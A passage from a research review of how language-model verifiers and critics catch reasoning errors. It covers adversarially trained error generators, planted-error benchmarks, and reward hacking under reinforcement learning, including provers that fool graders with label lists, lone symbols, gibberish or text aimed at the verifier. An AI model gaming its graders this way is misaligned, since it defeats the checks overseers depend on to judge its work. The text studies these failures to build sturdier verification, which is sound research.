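If the generator kept to its list, none of this increase came from uncatalogued errors. The generator may have written harder examples of the listed types or shifted toward the types the critic missed most. A shift could explain the whole increase only if miss rates differed widely between types. Suppose half of the initial errors were calculation errors with a miss rate of 10%, and the other half were logical errors with a miss rate of 31.2%. The average miss rate would be 20.6%, and logical errors would have to make up 96% of the total to raise it to 30.3%.

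Verifiers' miss rates for different error types may be closer together than that. The untrained ProofVerifier's miss rates for its three types, for example, were within 12 points of each other. If the initial critic's miss rates were as similar, a partial switch between types would explain little of the 10-point rise, and most of it would come from a shift within types. This is the most likely reading, but it is an inference because Chen and colleagues did not count the types. The rise also does not require new skill, since training may only have made the errors that already passed more common.

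The round 1 critic had trained only on the initial generator's errors, yet it caught more than 85% of the later generators' errors. This is further evidence that those generators had not moved to error types absent from its training data, since it should then have missed many more. However, part of its success came from rejecting steps more readily. On PRM800K's test steps, it rejected 40.6% of correct steps, up from 32.2% for the initial critic.

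Acceptance by the round 1 critic also rose by less than 3 points between the initial and final generators. Most of the generator's gain therefore seems specific to the initial critic's weaknesses, which one round of retraining largely removed.

The tests on PRM800K also provide a rough baseline for honest mistakes. The initial critic accepted 25.8% of them, compared with 20.6% of the initial generator's deliberate errors and 30.3% of the final generator's. Deliberate errors were therefore easier to catch than honest ones at first, and slightly harder later. The comparison is loose because the honest mistakes came from other problems and models and did not have to pass the solver test.

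### Whether the generator keeps to its list

The instruction to choose from the five types did not change during training. A drift penalty and an added imitation loss on the original examples also pushed the generator toward its earlier behavior. But the reward did not depend on whether the error matched the type the generator had named. The generator could label its error a calculation error, misapply a theorem instead, and still receive +1.

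In one published example, the generator's error only loosely matches its stated type. The problem is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4, and the correct step gives 1121. The generator specifies a calculation error, in particular an incorrect simplification, and writes 11121. Duplicating a digit is a calculation error in a broad sense, but it is not an incorrect simplification.

Chen and colleagues released the critic's training data and two versions of the critic, but no generator. The data should contain the generators' faulty steps, since the critic trained on them. Researchers could sort those steps by type without relying on the generators' labels, but they would need types narrower than the original five, which are broad enough to cover almost any mistake.

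*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes a similar contest, in which a generator corrupts correct steps and a reward model judges each one. The paper calls the generator's errors increasingly subtle, which concerns their difficulty and leaves open whether their types change.

A better test would remove the restriction partway through. *CAP-CoT* (2026) does this in a method for improving prompts. A challenger model writes plausible but wrong reasoning, starting from four families of error called jump, confusion, fuzzy and wrapper. Once feedback is available, the method rewrites the challenger's prompt to target a particular solver's weaknesses, and the challenger no longer has to keep to the four families. Classifying its errors from before and after this change would show whether an error-writing model goes outside a given list when allowed to. The challenger targets a solver,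 so the result might not hold for one that targets a verifier.

### Catching honest mistakes

Training a critic on errors designed to fool it is useful only if the critic also gets better at catching unintentional errors. Chen and colleagues tested for this improvement on three datasets of steps that people had checked.

| Test | Initial critic | Round 1 critic | Final critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
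| PRM800K, errors caught | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| DeltaBench, errors caught | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |

The improvement on ProcessBench, which contains solutions from 12 models, suggests that the sneaky errors overlap with honest ones. That overlap is partly by design, since the generator learned to make errors by imitating honest mistakes. In one example, the final critic caught a step that the initial critic had accepted, which wrongly concludes that 1/k₁ = 1 is incompatible with k₁ = 1. The final critic labeled it a logical error, a type that was already on the list.

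On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions from reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, the critic's average rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because it accepted more correct steps. The share of errors it caught fell by 11 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the test contains roughly 770 errors.

The final critic was still better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. The initial critic rejected 64.0% of wrong steps and 54.1% of correct ones, a difference of about 10 points, while the final critic rejected 52.8% and 31.8%, a difference of 21. But a prover trained for acceptance benefits from whatever the critic misses, and the miss rate on these errors rose from 36.0% to 47.2%, which a developer who looked only at the average would not notice.

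The critic was trained on short solutions by Llama and Qwen models, so the style of long solutions may have misled it. Alternatively, long solutions may contain types of error that the generator never wrote. The DeltaBench results are not broken down by error type, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

The same design has improved detectors outside mathematics. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a detector of unsupported claims to reward a generator, then trained the detector on the generator's output. With this method, a small model matched or outperformed advanced ones on two benchmarks.

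### The Hide and Seek Game

Zou and colleagues do not restrict the type of error, although they prompt the model to avoid trivial ones. A single model, Qwen3-4B, plays two roles under different prompts. The sneaky role writes a wrong solution, and the diagnosing role writes a report on what is wrong with it. Another model, which is not trained, then uses the report to try to correct the solution.

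The reward combines a main goal with a secondary one:

- R(main, secondary) = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

The sneaky role's main goal is a wrong answer in the required format and of acceptable length. Its secondary goal is for the diagnosis and the correction to fail, and the same formula combines those two failures. If both roles follow the rules on format and length, the equations give these rewards:

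| Outcome | Reward for the sneaky role |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer, diagnosis calls it correct, correction fails | 0.99 |
| Wrong answer, diagnosis calls it correct, correction succeeds | 0.83 |
| Wrong answer, diagnosis calls it wrong, correction fails | 0.76 |
| Wrong answer, diagnosis calls it wrong, correction succeeds | 0.61 |
| Correct answer | 0.05 or less |

The diagnosing role sees the reference answer, so it can usually tell that a solution is wrong by comparing final answers. Once it has learned to do this, the two highest rewards should become rare. The sneaky role can then raise its reward from 0.61 to 0.76 by writing an error that the diagnosis does not explain well enough for the third model to fix.

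That goal differs from winning a verifier's acceptance. The model that attempts the correction also works without the question, which could favor misreadings. If it received the b = 16 solution to the sticker problem, the algebra would be consistent with 2b + 8 = 40, and only the report could show that the equation was wrong.

### Different opponents, different errors

Zou and colleagues compared the full game with two other ways of training the same model. The first rewarded wrong answers that scored highly with a fixed, existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. This was the imitation of Kirchner and colleagues' method mentioned earlier. The second rewarded wrong answers without using an opponent.

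They then looked for two types of easy error. In a *result shift*, the reasoning is correct but the final answer is changed. In *explicit contamination*, the solution contains an obvious mistake or reveals that it is wrong. A solution can show both. The test problems came from the NuminaMath-TIR collection, and the published percentages all fit a test set of 94 problems.

| Opponent in training | Types of error | Failed corrections |
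|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing role | 92.6% showed neither type | 56.2% |
| Reward-model rater | 94.6% contained a visible mistake | 38.5% |
| None | 31.9% had a changed answer, and nearly half showed at least one of the two types | 27.4% |

With no opponent, changing the last line is an easy way to produce a wrong solution. This fails against the diagnosing role because the third model can read the right answer from the correct working that remains. A visible mistake is also easy to report and repair. Only 7 of the 94 solutions from the full game showed either type of error.

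Zou and colleagues report a different weakness in the rater, which tended to favor solutions that included an admission of the error or correct reasoning before it. About 89 of the 94 solutions produced by training against the rater contained a mistake that a person would easily notice, even though the prompt told the model to avoid trivial errors.

An optimized prover's best way past a particular verifier can therefore be an error that is familiar to every human grader. For example, many solutions that reach the right result and then abandon it contradict themselves, and even the two-entry list from the sticker problem includes contradictions between steps.

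Filtering alone is unlikely to explain the rater's result. Based on the published shares, roughly 20% to 40% of the errors made without an opponent contained a visible mistake. A verifier with yes/no verdicts could raise that share to 94.6% by filtering only if it missed visible mistakes at least 25 times as often as other errors. But the rater gives graded scores, and training on them can change the mix of errors much more than filtering does.

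The no-opponent run is also the closest thing to a control, because it kept the sneaky prompt and the reward for wrong answers, but it is not a baseline for the errors the model makes when it tries to answer correctly. Zou and colleagues did not classify Qwen3-4B's ordinary mistakes or its errors under the sneaky prompt before training, so part of the 92.6% may have already been present then.

With 94 problems per condition, chance in the choice of problems cannot explain such large differences, but chance in training might. The counts appear to come from one trained model per opponent, and a training run can settle on a single trick, so another run against the same rater might have exploited a different weakness.

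The 92.6% also doesn't show where the game's errors fall in a mathematical catalog. Zou and colleagues chose the two types to describe errors that were easy to correct, and put everything else in the remainder. Those 87 errors could be false calculations, misread conditions, unproved claims, or a type of error that no catalog lists. The released data include the deceptive errors and the reports on them, so other researchers could classify the errors.

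#### What a failed correction measures

The failure rates in the table are averages over five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Each model diagnosed a wrong solution and then tried to correct it. A failure can mean that the error was well hidden or that the problem was hard. With the rater as opponent, nearly every solution contained a visible mistake, yet 38.5% of the corrections failed.

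All three methods used the same problems, so problem difficulty alone cannot explain why the game's errors were the hardest to correct. But Zou and colleagues gave the game an advantage by keeping the version of its model with the lowest correction success, the same measure they used to compare the methods.

Training also improved the diagnoses within the game. With reports from the trained diagnosing role, the five models corrected an average of 66% to 70% of the game's sneaky errors across three test sets, compared with 36% to 53% with their own reports. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Zou and colleagues did not test whether the improvement carried over to honest mistakes.

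### Weaknesses that judges share

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that optimized errors can fool verifiers other than the one used in training, although the rater's result could suggest otherwise. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on grade-school problems against a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards.

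After the first round of training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before. For 117 of these, none of the three had previously accepted the answer. Optimization against one judge had therefore found weaknesses that all three shared, and checking the answers with a different model would not have removed those weaknesses.

This differs from Self-Play Critic, where the gain against the initial critic hardly carried over to the round 1 critic, most likely because the round 1 critic had trained on the initial generator's errors. A second verifier from another family may have the same gaps as the first, but training on optimized errors may close them.

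## Planted errors: what verifiers catch inside and outside their training types

The filtering formulas use a miss rate for each type of error. The most direct way to measure that rate is to plant errors of that type and count how many the verifier misses. The results also bear on the prediction that optimized provers' errors will fall outside a verifier's catalog, which assumes that verifiers catch the errors in their catalogs and do much worse on types left out of their training.

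### When the training data already contain the error

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach small language models to correct their own mistakes without reinforcement learning. They first trained models on correct solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and read the errors that these models still made. They then wrote a program that plants six kinds of error in a calculation:

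- wrongly adding or omitting a carry
- adding a random number between −10 and 10 to the result
- adding a random number between −100 and 100
- replacing one digit with a random digit
- replacing one digit with another that differs by at most 2
- replacing two neighboring digits

Wu and colleagues planted between one and four errors in one in five training solutions, and followed each error with an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. Half of the errors planted in addition steps were carry errors. They trained the model to produce the admission and the correction, but left the wrong step out of the training objective so that the model wouldn't learn to make it.

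Each model had a twin that was trained only on correct solutions and used to check whether the planted errors resembled real ones. The planting program ran 10,000 times at the first wrong step in each of 100 faulty solutions from the twin. For all three model families, it reproduced the twin's wrong step digit for digit at least once in more than 95% of cases, so the catalog included nearly all of the twin's multiplication errors.

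In the main test, the model received a solution that ended right after its first error. Wu and colleagues checked whether the model acknowledged the error in its next step. Some errors were planted, and others came from the twin.

| Model and task | Twin's errors that the program reproduced | Planted errors recognized | Twin's errors recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 95.3% | 100% | 78% |
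| gemma-3, multiplication | 99.0% | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Not measured | 94% | 8% |

In multiplication, gemma-3 missed 17% of planted errors but 80% of the errors that such a model actually makes, so a developer who relied on planted errors would have underestimated its miss rate. Qwen2.5 recognized multiplication errors much better, but it corrected only 40% of the twin's errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. Training on planted errors raised final accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 percentage points.

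The likely explanation is that an error's location affects how hard it is to catch. The program put carry errors in randomly chosen columns, while the twin made errors where it was prone to accept a wrong result as correct. A model with the same starting weights would tend to accept the same result. So the same wrong digits can be harder to catch in one calculation than in another, even when nothing has been optimized against a checker.

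Frequency may also affect recognition. The program reproduced the twin's exact error more than 15% of the time in 70% of the Qwen2.5 cases, but in only 30% of the gemma-3 cases. Qwen2.5 also had the smaller drop in recognition, though its coverage was slightly lower. Two models are too few to establish the pattern.

Wu and colleagues added the Sudoku task because a move is easy to check against the rules, whereas checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it. They planted illegal moves in 4×4 puzzles, as well as moves into cells where more than one number was still possible. Recognition fell even further than in multiplication, so the difficulty of checking cannot fully explain the drop. But they measured coverage only for multiplication, so the Sudoku result could partly reflect errors unlike the planted ones.

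The study tests self-correction, and a separate verifier might do better because it won't necessarily accept the prover's mistakes as correct. Self-Play Critic's critic, for example, trained on deliberate errors and got better at judging unintentional ones on ProcessBench, though it caught fewer of those in long solutions. Wu and colleagues' warning applies most directly to a verifier that starts from the same model as the prover.

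### Which planted types get through

*PRMBench* compares detection across a longer list of error types. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o modify correct solutions from PRM800K, using a different prompt for each type. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and found more than 92% of the modifications correct. One of the benchmark's nine sub-categories contains only correct alternative solutions and tests for false alarms.

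The scores below combine accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on wrong steps, and random guessing gets 50. The reward models are 14 open models that score individual steps. The proprietary models are four general-purpose systems, all from early 2025 or before.

| Planted flaw | Average position of first flaw | Reward models | Proprietary models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 7.8 | 50.5 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
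| Circular logic | 4.9 | 52.9 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Statement contrary to fact | 8.0 | 61.5 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 9.1 | 58.1 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Rule from another domain | 6.8 | 56.3 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| False statement made confidently | 11.4 | 64.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| Missing condition | 6.2 | 54.4 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Subtly altered statement | 8.3 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| No flaw, alternative solution | – | 95.3 | 99.3 | 96.2 |

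The reward models did no better than guessing on redundant steps. A redundant step leaves the solution correct, so a verifier that learned only to separate right from wrong has no basis for flagging it. Redundancy seems to be missing from the catalog. Both groups of models also scored poorly on missing conditions, even though these can invalidate an argument.

The ranking may partly reflect where in the solutions GPT-4o put the flaws. Song and colleagues found that some reward models detect later errors better than earlier ones. Across the eight flawed categories, the rank correlation between the errors' average position and the reward models' average score is 0.76. But position can't explain the whole ranking, because the proprietary models' accuracy was stable across positions and they too scored lowest on missing conditions and circular logic.

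Song and colleagues also report some models' accuracy on correct and wrong steps separately, which gives the miss rates that these combined scores don't. One reward model, RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 13% of wrong ones, while GPT-4o caught 58% of wrong ones. Many of the missed errors were of types that any list of known errors would include, such as contradictions and false statements.

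A developer might not discover this from the usual test of a reward model, which is whether it can pick a correct answer from several attempts. Song and colleagues ran this test on seven reward models. Of these, Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest *PRMBench* score and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B the highest. Yet when each chose one of eight solutions, Math-Shepherd-7B was right slightly more often, at 74.3% compared with 73.4%.

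#### Making hidden premises visible

An error of omission is hard to catch partly because the verifier has no written step to flag. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tried to solve this by changing the format of the proof. Their system rewrites a solution as a sequence of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate judges then check whether each justification covers the entire change.

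Suppose a proof divides by x without showing that x is not zero. In ordinary prose, the reader has to notice the missing condition. In *Theoria*'s format, the proof must add "x is not zero" to a state before using it, so a judge can check the justification for that condition. If the condition never appears, the judge should reject the division. Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that the format would help with hidden premises and invented citations, because it exposes them, but not with arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems, which are visible in either format.

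*Theoria* tested the prediction on 95 machine-generated proofs from 15 fields, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 with web search judged every proof once by *Theoria*'s method and once with a single assessment of the whole proof.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by holistic judging | Caught by *Theoria*'s method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 20 (62.5%) | 29 (90.6%) |
| Invented citation | 20 | 18 (90%) | 20 (100%) |
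| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95%) | 19 (95%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) |

The results fit the prediction. In a smaller set of 24 handwritten proofs, the holistic judge missed only two errors, both hidden premises. The counts are too small to show that the two methods are equal on the other types, but the difference on hidden premises is unlikely to be due to chance.

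The cause of the improvement is less certain because the methods differ in more than format. *Theoria* splits the proof into steps for specialized judges and tells its computation judge to check for hidden assumptions. Some of the gain could therefore come from more checking or a more explicit catalog.

These figures also give a measured example of filtering. Hidden premises make up 34% of the planted errors but 75% (12 of 16) of those the holistic judge missed. Hidden premises are still a familiar type of error that most lists of proof errors could include.

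A table like this cannot give a miss rate for a type of error that nobody planted. Saldivar and Slivinski warn that their method may miss misreadings of the problem, which include the sticker mistranslation. In *Theoria*, a judge compares the initial state with the problem's wording, but none of the 95 proofs contained a misreading, so the test does not show how often that check catches them.

The order of difficulty also varies between benchmarks. Circular logic was among the hardest categories in *PRMBench*, while both methods caught all nine circular proofs in *Theoria*'s test. GPT-5.5 is a much newer model, and the two studies also define circularity differently. *PRMBench* treats it as a form of redundancy, which need not make the conclusion false. Miss rates therefore depend on the verifier and on how the errors were planted, so one study's rate for an error type may not apply to a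 type of the same name in another study.

#### The breadth of "logical gap"

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their handmade set, *Trojan-Bench(H)*, has 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. The labels on these solutions divide as follows:

| Label | Count | Share |
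|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | 27 | 35% |
| Misapplied theorem | 18 | 23% |
| Conceptual error | 12 | 16% |
| Computational slip | 8 | 10% |
| Incomplete justification | 6 | 8% |
| None | 6 | 8% |

Ospanov and colleagues say that "logical gap" is the widest category and hard to define with one term, so many unjustified claims fall under it. They used it most because such errors are easy to control and spot. The mix of errors therefore reflects what was convenient to plant, as with Chi and Wang's templates. "Logical gap" is also hard to distinguish from "incomplete justification", which covers proofs that leave some conditions or steps unexplained.

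The detection results are for grades, not individual errors. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in grade more heavily than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. Models that had a reference solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70, and without them the best model reached 0.53. Verifiers of new proofs usually have neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme.

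With the reference material, most models graded too high, GPT-4o by about 3 points on average. This suggests the models missed planted errors, but a lenient grader could also notice an error and deduct too little. Ospanov and colleagues do not break the grades down by error type, so we cannot yet tell from the benchmark whether models miss logical gaps more often than computational slips.

### Leaving types out of the training data

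None of these comparisons controlled which error types a verifier had trained on. To learn whether training on some types helps a verifier catch others, researchers have to withhold some types from training and test on those.

An early experiment by Mita and Yanaka (2021), in *Do Grammatical Error Correction Models Realize Grammatical Generalization?*, came close to testing a model on unseen error types. They trained a model to correct five types of grammatical error, withholding only particular word patterns within each type. For example, the model might learn to change "run" to "runs" and then have to change "smile" to "smiles".

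On artificial sentences with a small vocabulary, its score for correcting subject–verb agreement fell from 99.6 out of 100 on familiar patterns to 46.1 on new ones. The score for word order fell least, from 99.1 to 84.0. On sentences written by language learners, the agreement score fell from 87.8 to 6.3. One example of a withheld pattern raised the score on that pattern from 44.2 to 48.1, and two examples raised it to 58.8.

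Detection declined much less than correction when the errors were unfamiliar. On the artificial sentences, the model usually changed something at the location of an unfamiliar error, even when it chose the wrong replacement. This is mildly encouraging, because a verifier only needs to detect errors. But Mita and Yanaka counted any edit at the right place as a detection, and they reported this comparison only for the artificial sentences.

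They also avoided pretrained models, because nobody can be sure which patterns were in such a model's training data. The same problem affects any test of a modern verifier on a withheld error type. Developers can remove circular arguments from its verification training, but its pretraining data probably included text about them. The test then measures whether the verifier can apply what it learned in pretraining. This is still useful, since real uncatalogued errors may also be familiar from pretraining.

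Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, withheld whole error types when training a detector. The detector judges each step of a model's work on tasks that use software tools, reading the model's internal activity instead of its text. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one. Leaving one of four error types out of training lowered AUROC by at most 0.025, and leaving out two lowered it by at most 0.032.

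Such a drop would have little effect on the mix of accepted errors. Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.813 for the full detector on one benchmark. Suppose this value applies to listed types and the AUROC for an omitted type is 0.788. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the detector wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps, it misses about 51% of listed errors and 56% of omitted ones. If omitted types made up 10% of errors before filtering, they would make up about 11% of the errors accepted. However, two of the test sets for withheld types were very small, and a verifier that reads only text may generalize differently.

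The same work contains a less reassuring result about cases left out of training. Kim and colleagues first tested simpler detectors, trained only on steps with no earlier mistakes, on solutions where an earlier step was wrong. In the sticker problem, this would be like asking whether b = 16 is right after the line 2b + 8 = 40. The step agrees with that faulty equation, whereas going back to 2b − 8 = 40 would contradict it.

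Detectors that used the model's hidden states, its internal representation of the text, did no better than chance on such cases. They tended to rate steps that continued the mistake above steps that repaired it. A detector based on attention, which reflects which parts of the text the model draws on, did well above chance. A verifier may therefore handle a new type of error but fail on a familiar one in a setting its training omitted.

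Leaving out one type of error did matter in Wu and colleagues' Sudoku experiments. When they planted only illegal moves in the training data, and no moves that were legal but not yet justified, the model did not learn to correct errors. They mention this in passing and give no figures, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that omitting an error type can matter if that type accounts for many of a model's real mistakes.

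#### From logic to mathematics

A new subject is a harder test for a verifier than an error type left out of its training. Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B on errors planted in chains of symbolic logic, then tested it on the mathematical solutions in ProcessBench. Its average score rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Some of what it learned about logic, or at least about the task, must have carried over. But the starting score was so low that the model may only have learned how to report the first wrong step.

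The 19.2 is also far below the 69.5 that PathFinder-PRM scored after training on mathematical solutions. The two verifiers differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that training on planted logic errors is a poor substitute for training on mistakes in the subject itself.

General-purpose models that had not been trained on Chi and Wang's dataset varied widely in how well they found its planted errors. Gemini 3.1 found the first unsupported step in 82.5% of 100 chains, GPT-5 in 57.5% and GPT-4o in 16.0%. One model can therefore catch most errors of a type missing from its training, while another misses most of them.

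A fuller test would train a separate verifier for each type in a catalog, replacing that type's examples with the same number of other errors. Comparing each verifier with one trained on every type would show how much the omission weakens detection. If the drop were small for most types, developers would have reason to worry less about uncatalogued errors and more about difficult examples of listed ones.

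### Inserted errors and natural ones

The gap between planted and real errors also matters outside arithmetic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a critic on model-written programs into which people had inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred critiques by models to critiques by human reviewers in 63% of cases. Training on inserted bugs can therefore produce a critic that is useful for real ones. But the 63% figure doesn't measure how many bugs the critic missed, because people's preferences also depend on how clear and helpful a critique is.

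*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares the two kinds of training data more directly. It describes reward heads, small scoring components that choose among several image captions by the same model. Heads trained on captions with planted alterations did not reduce mentions of objects absent from the image. The researchers then changed only the source of the bad examples, using captions that the model had written and a low-compute verifier had marked wrong. A head trained on 3,462 pairs with these bad examples cut the rate of captions with invented objects by 5.1 percentage points compared with the model's default output, and by 4.1 points on a task outside its training.

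This is the same contrast that Wu and colleagues found, here in a system that judges finished outputs. Despite the improvement, the new head did worse on standard benchmarks, so a developer choosing by benchmark score could have picked the head that was less useful in practice.

How errors are planted also matters. When Wu and colleagues asked language models to insert realistic errors, the models often pointed out the mistake in the text or wrote something implausible. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having a model criticize and revise its own planted errors. Even so, the graders they tested agreed with the reference grades slightly less on handmade solutions than on machine-made ones (average kappa was 0.07 lower), probably because the errors that people planted were harder to judge.

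Training on the machine-made set helped a small grader, Qwen3.5-9B, mainly when it had a reference solution. Its kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with one and from 0.06 to 0.07 without. The training set included solutions to problems from the same olympiad, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those problems.

An advantage on planted errors can also disappear on natural ones. *Theoria* caught 94.7% of the planted errors in the larger test, compared with 83.2% for holistic judging. Saldivar and Slivinski then ran both methods on a model's ordinary answers to 185 expert-level questions. *Theoria* accepted 105 answers, of which 9 did not match the answer key. Two holistic judges had 8 and 7 wrong answers among their 105 most confident acceptances. Hidden premises made up a third of the planted errors and may have been less common among the natural ones.

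The three methods tended to fail on different questions. All three accepted a wrong answer on only 2 of the 15 questions where at least one did. When Saldivar and Slivinski accepted an answer only if at least two of the methods did, 102 of the 109 accepted answers were correct. Combining different kinds of verifier may therefore catch errors that giving any one of them a longer list of errors would not.

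Planted errors are thus better for comparing verifiers on a known type of error than for predicting which errors a prover will get past them. The prediction is hardest when the prover has adapted to the verifier, and Saldivar and Slivinski say they did not test *Theoria* against such a prover. In *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) found that judges missed planted errors more often when the errors had been refined against judges.

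## Ordinary reinforcement learning against imperfect graders

In most reinforcement learning, the model learns whatever earns the grader's approval. Researchers don't plant errors or ask the model to be wrong, although they do with a sneaky prover. The total number of flaws matters as much as the mix of flaws, because training usually also makes the model more capable, which by itself changes the mix.

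### Shortcuts that work on every problem

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An ordinary checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. A model can pass this check without finding a general rule by listing the label of each train ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east").

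A stricter checker renames all the trains and cars before checking an answer. A real rule still works, because the red car is still red, but a list of names fails because the old names no longer exist. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B, that differed only in which checker supplied the reward. With the ordinary checker supplying it, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250 of 500. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the stricter score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter checker supplying the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

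This is evidence that closing a loophole in a grader does not necessarily push errors elsewhere. However, the score gap detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead list each eastbound train's distinctive combination of cars, which would pass both checks without capturing any general pattern. If the second copy had switched to such rules, the score gap would still have been zero.

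Other models also took the shortcut. Of the 498 cases Helff and colleagues found, 458 came from the harder half of the puzzles, where a genuine rule is hard to find. Olmo 3 32B never used the shortcut in 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning of the same kind, used it 13 times. GPT-5 once disguised the shortcut by writing a list of car names in the form of a general rule. A person would be less likely to notice this than a plain list, but renaming exposes both equally well.

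A cruder trick defeated a verifier for mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of checking a final answer against a known one. Programs with handwritten rules were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but rejected 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck the rejected answers. Provers trained with this combination averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for those trained with the rules alone.

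They then fine-tuned the small model on labeled examples. The fine-tuned model recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and was right more often when it accepted an answer. But it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's separate assessment of the answers fell. The prover had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of meaningless text. No list of mathematical mistakes would include these answers, and the total number of errors rose.

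Huang and colleagues also planted answers of this kind in 471 problems. The table shows how often three verifiers accepted them. The third, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

| Planted answer | Small model before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone symbol | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.2% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Opening phrase that vouches for the answer | 21.7% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
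| Instructions aimed at the verifier | 5.3% | 16.1% | 0.4% |

These miss rates would not have predicted which flaws the provers exploited in training. Fine-tuning halved the miss rate for planted gibberish, yet the prover used gibberish against the fine-tuned verifier. The original small model accepted lone symbols nearly as often as the fine-tuned verifier did, but the prover trained against it did not exploit this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their provers were too weak to discover the flaw.

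Training against xVerify-3B produced no such exploit, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. This is better evidence against displacement than the renaming test, because GPT-4o's assessment counts any wrong final answer, whatever trick produced it, though it misses bad reasoning behind a correct answer. Huang and colleagues attribute the lack of an exploit to xVerify's direct verdicts, which leave no written reasoning for a prover to steer. xVerify's different training data could also be responsible. Its size probably isn't, because a version with half a billion parameters resisted the planted answers equally well.

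### Mistakes that the model already made

Weak grading does not always lead to new exploits. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write Python programs and rewarded them for passing the tests that came with each task. With only about three tests per task, wrong programs often passed. The tests serve as an error catalog, since they catch only bugs that appear on the tested inputs. For comparison, Zhang trained the same models on the same tasks with a different set of about 100 tests per task.

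Before training, 15.3% of the main model's programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set. During training, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last. In two other model families, the share stayed flat or fell. Extending training to 800 steps did not raise it either.

The trained models' errors also looked the same as the untrained models'. Zhang examined 11 test weaknesses that the trained models hit repeatedly, each with a characteristic wrong output. For 9 of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'. This is close to the comparison with a filtered baseline needed to answer the question, and it shows no clear shift.

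The theory of yes/no verdicts predicts this result, since every program that passes earns the same reward. All 55 buggy programs that exploited the most heavily used weakness were different from one another, even though Zhang used no drift penalty and training could have collapsed onto one wrong program.

A program could fail the larger set of tests without being wrong. Zhang sorted all 2,821 such failures from the main model under rules that a person had approved, and confirmed real bugs in only 48%. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, different conventions or time limits. Under an earlier version of the rules, the share of real bugs was 69%, so a count of optimized errors can depend heavily on how carefully someone checks them.

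The larger test set removed the inflated rewards, but after 400 steps, models trained on it were only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks than models trained on the original tests. Both groups had improved. Zhang scored the new tasks with the same kind of extra tests, so the comparison could not detect a shift toward bugs that those tests miss.

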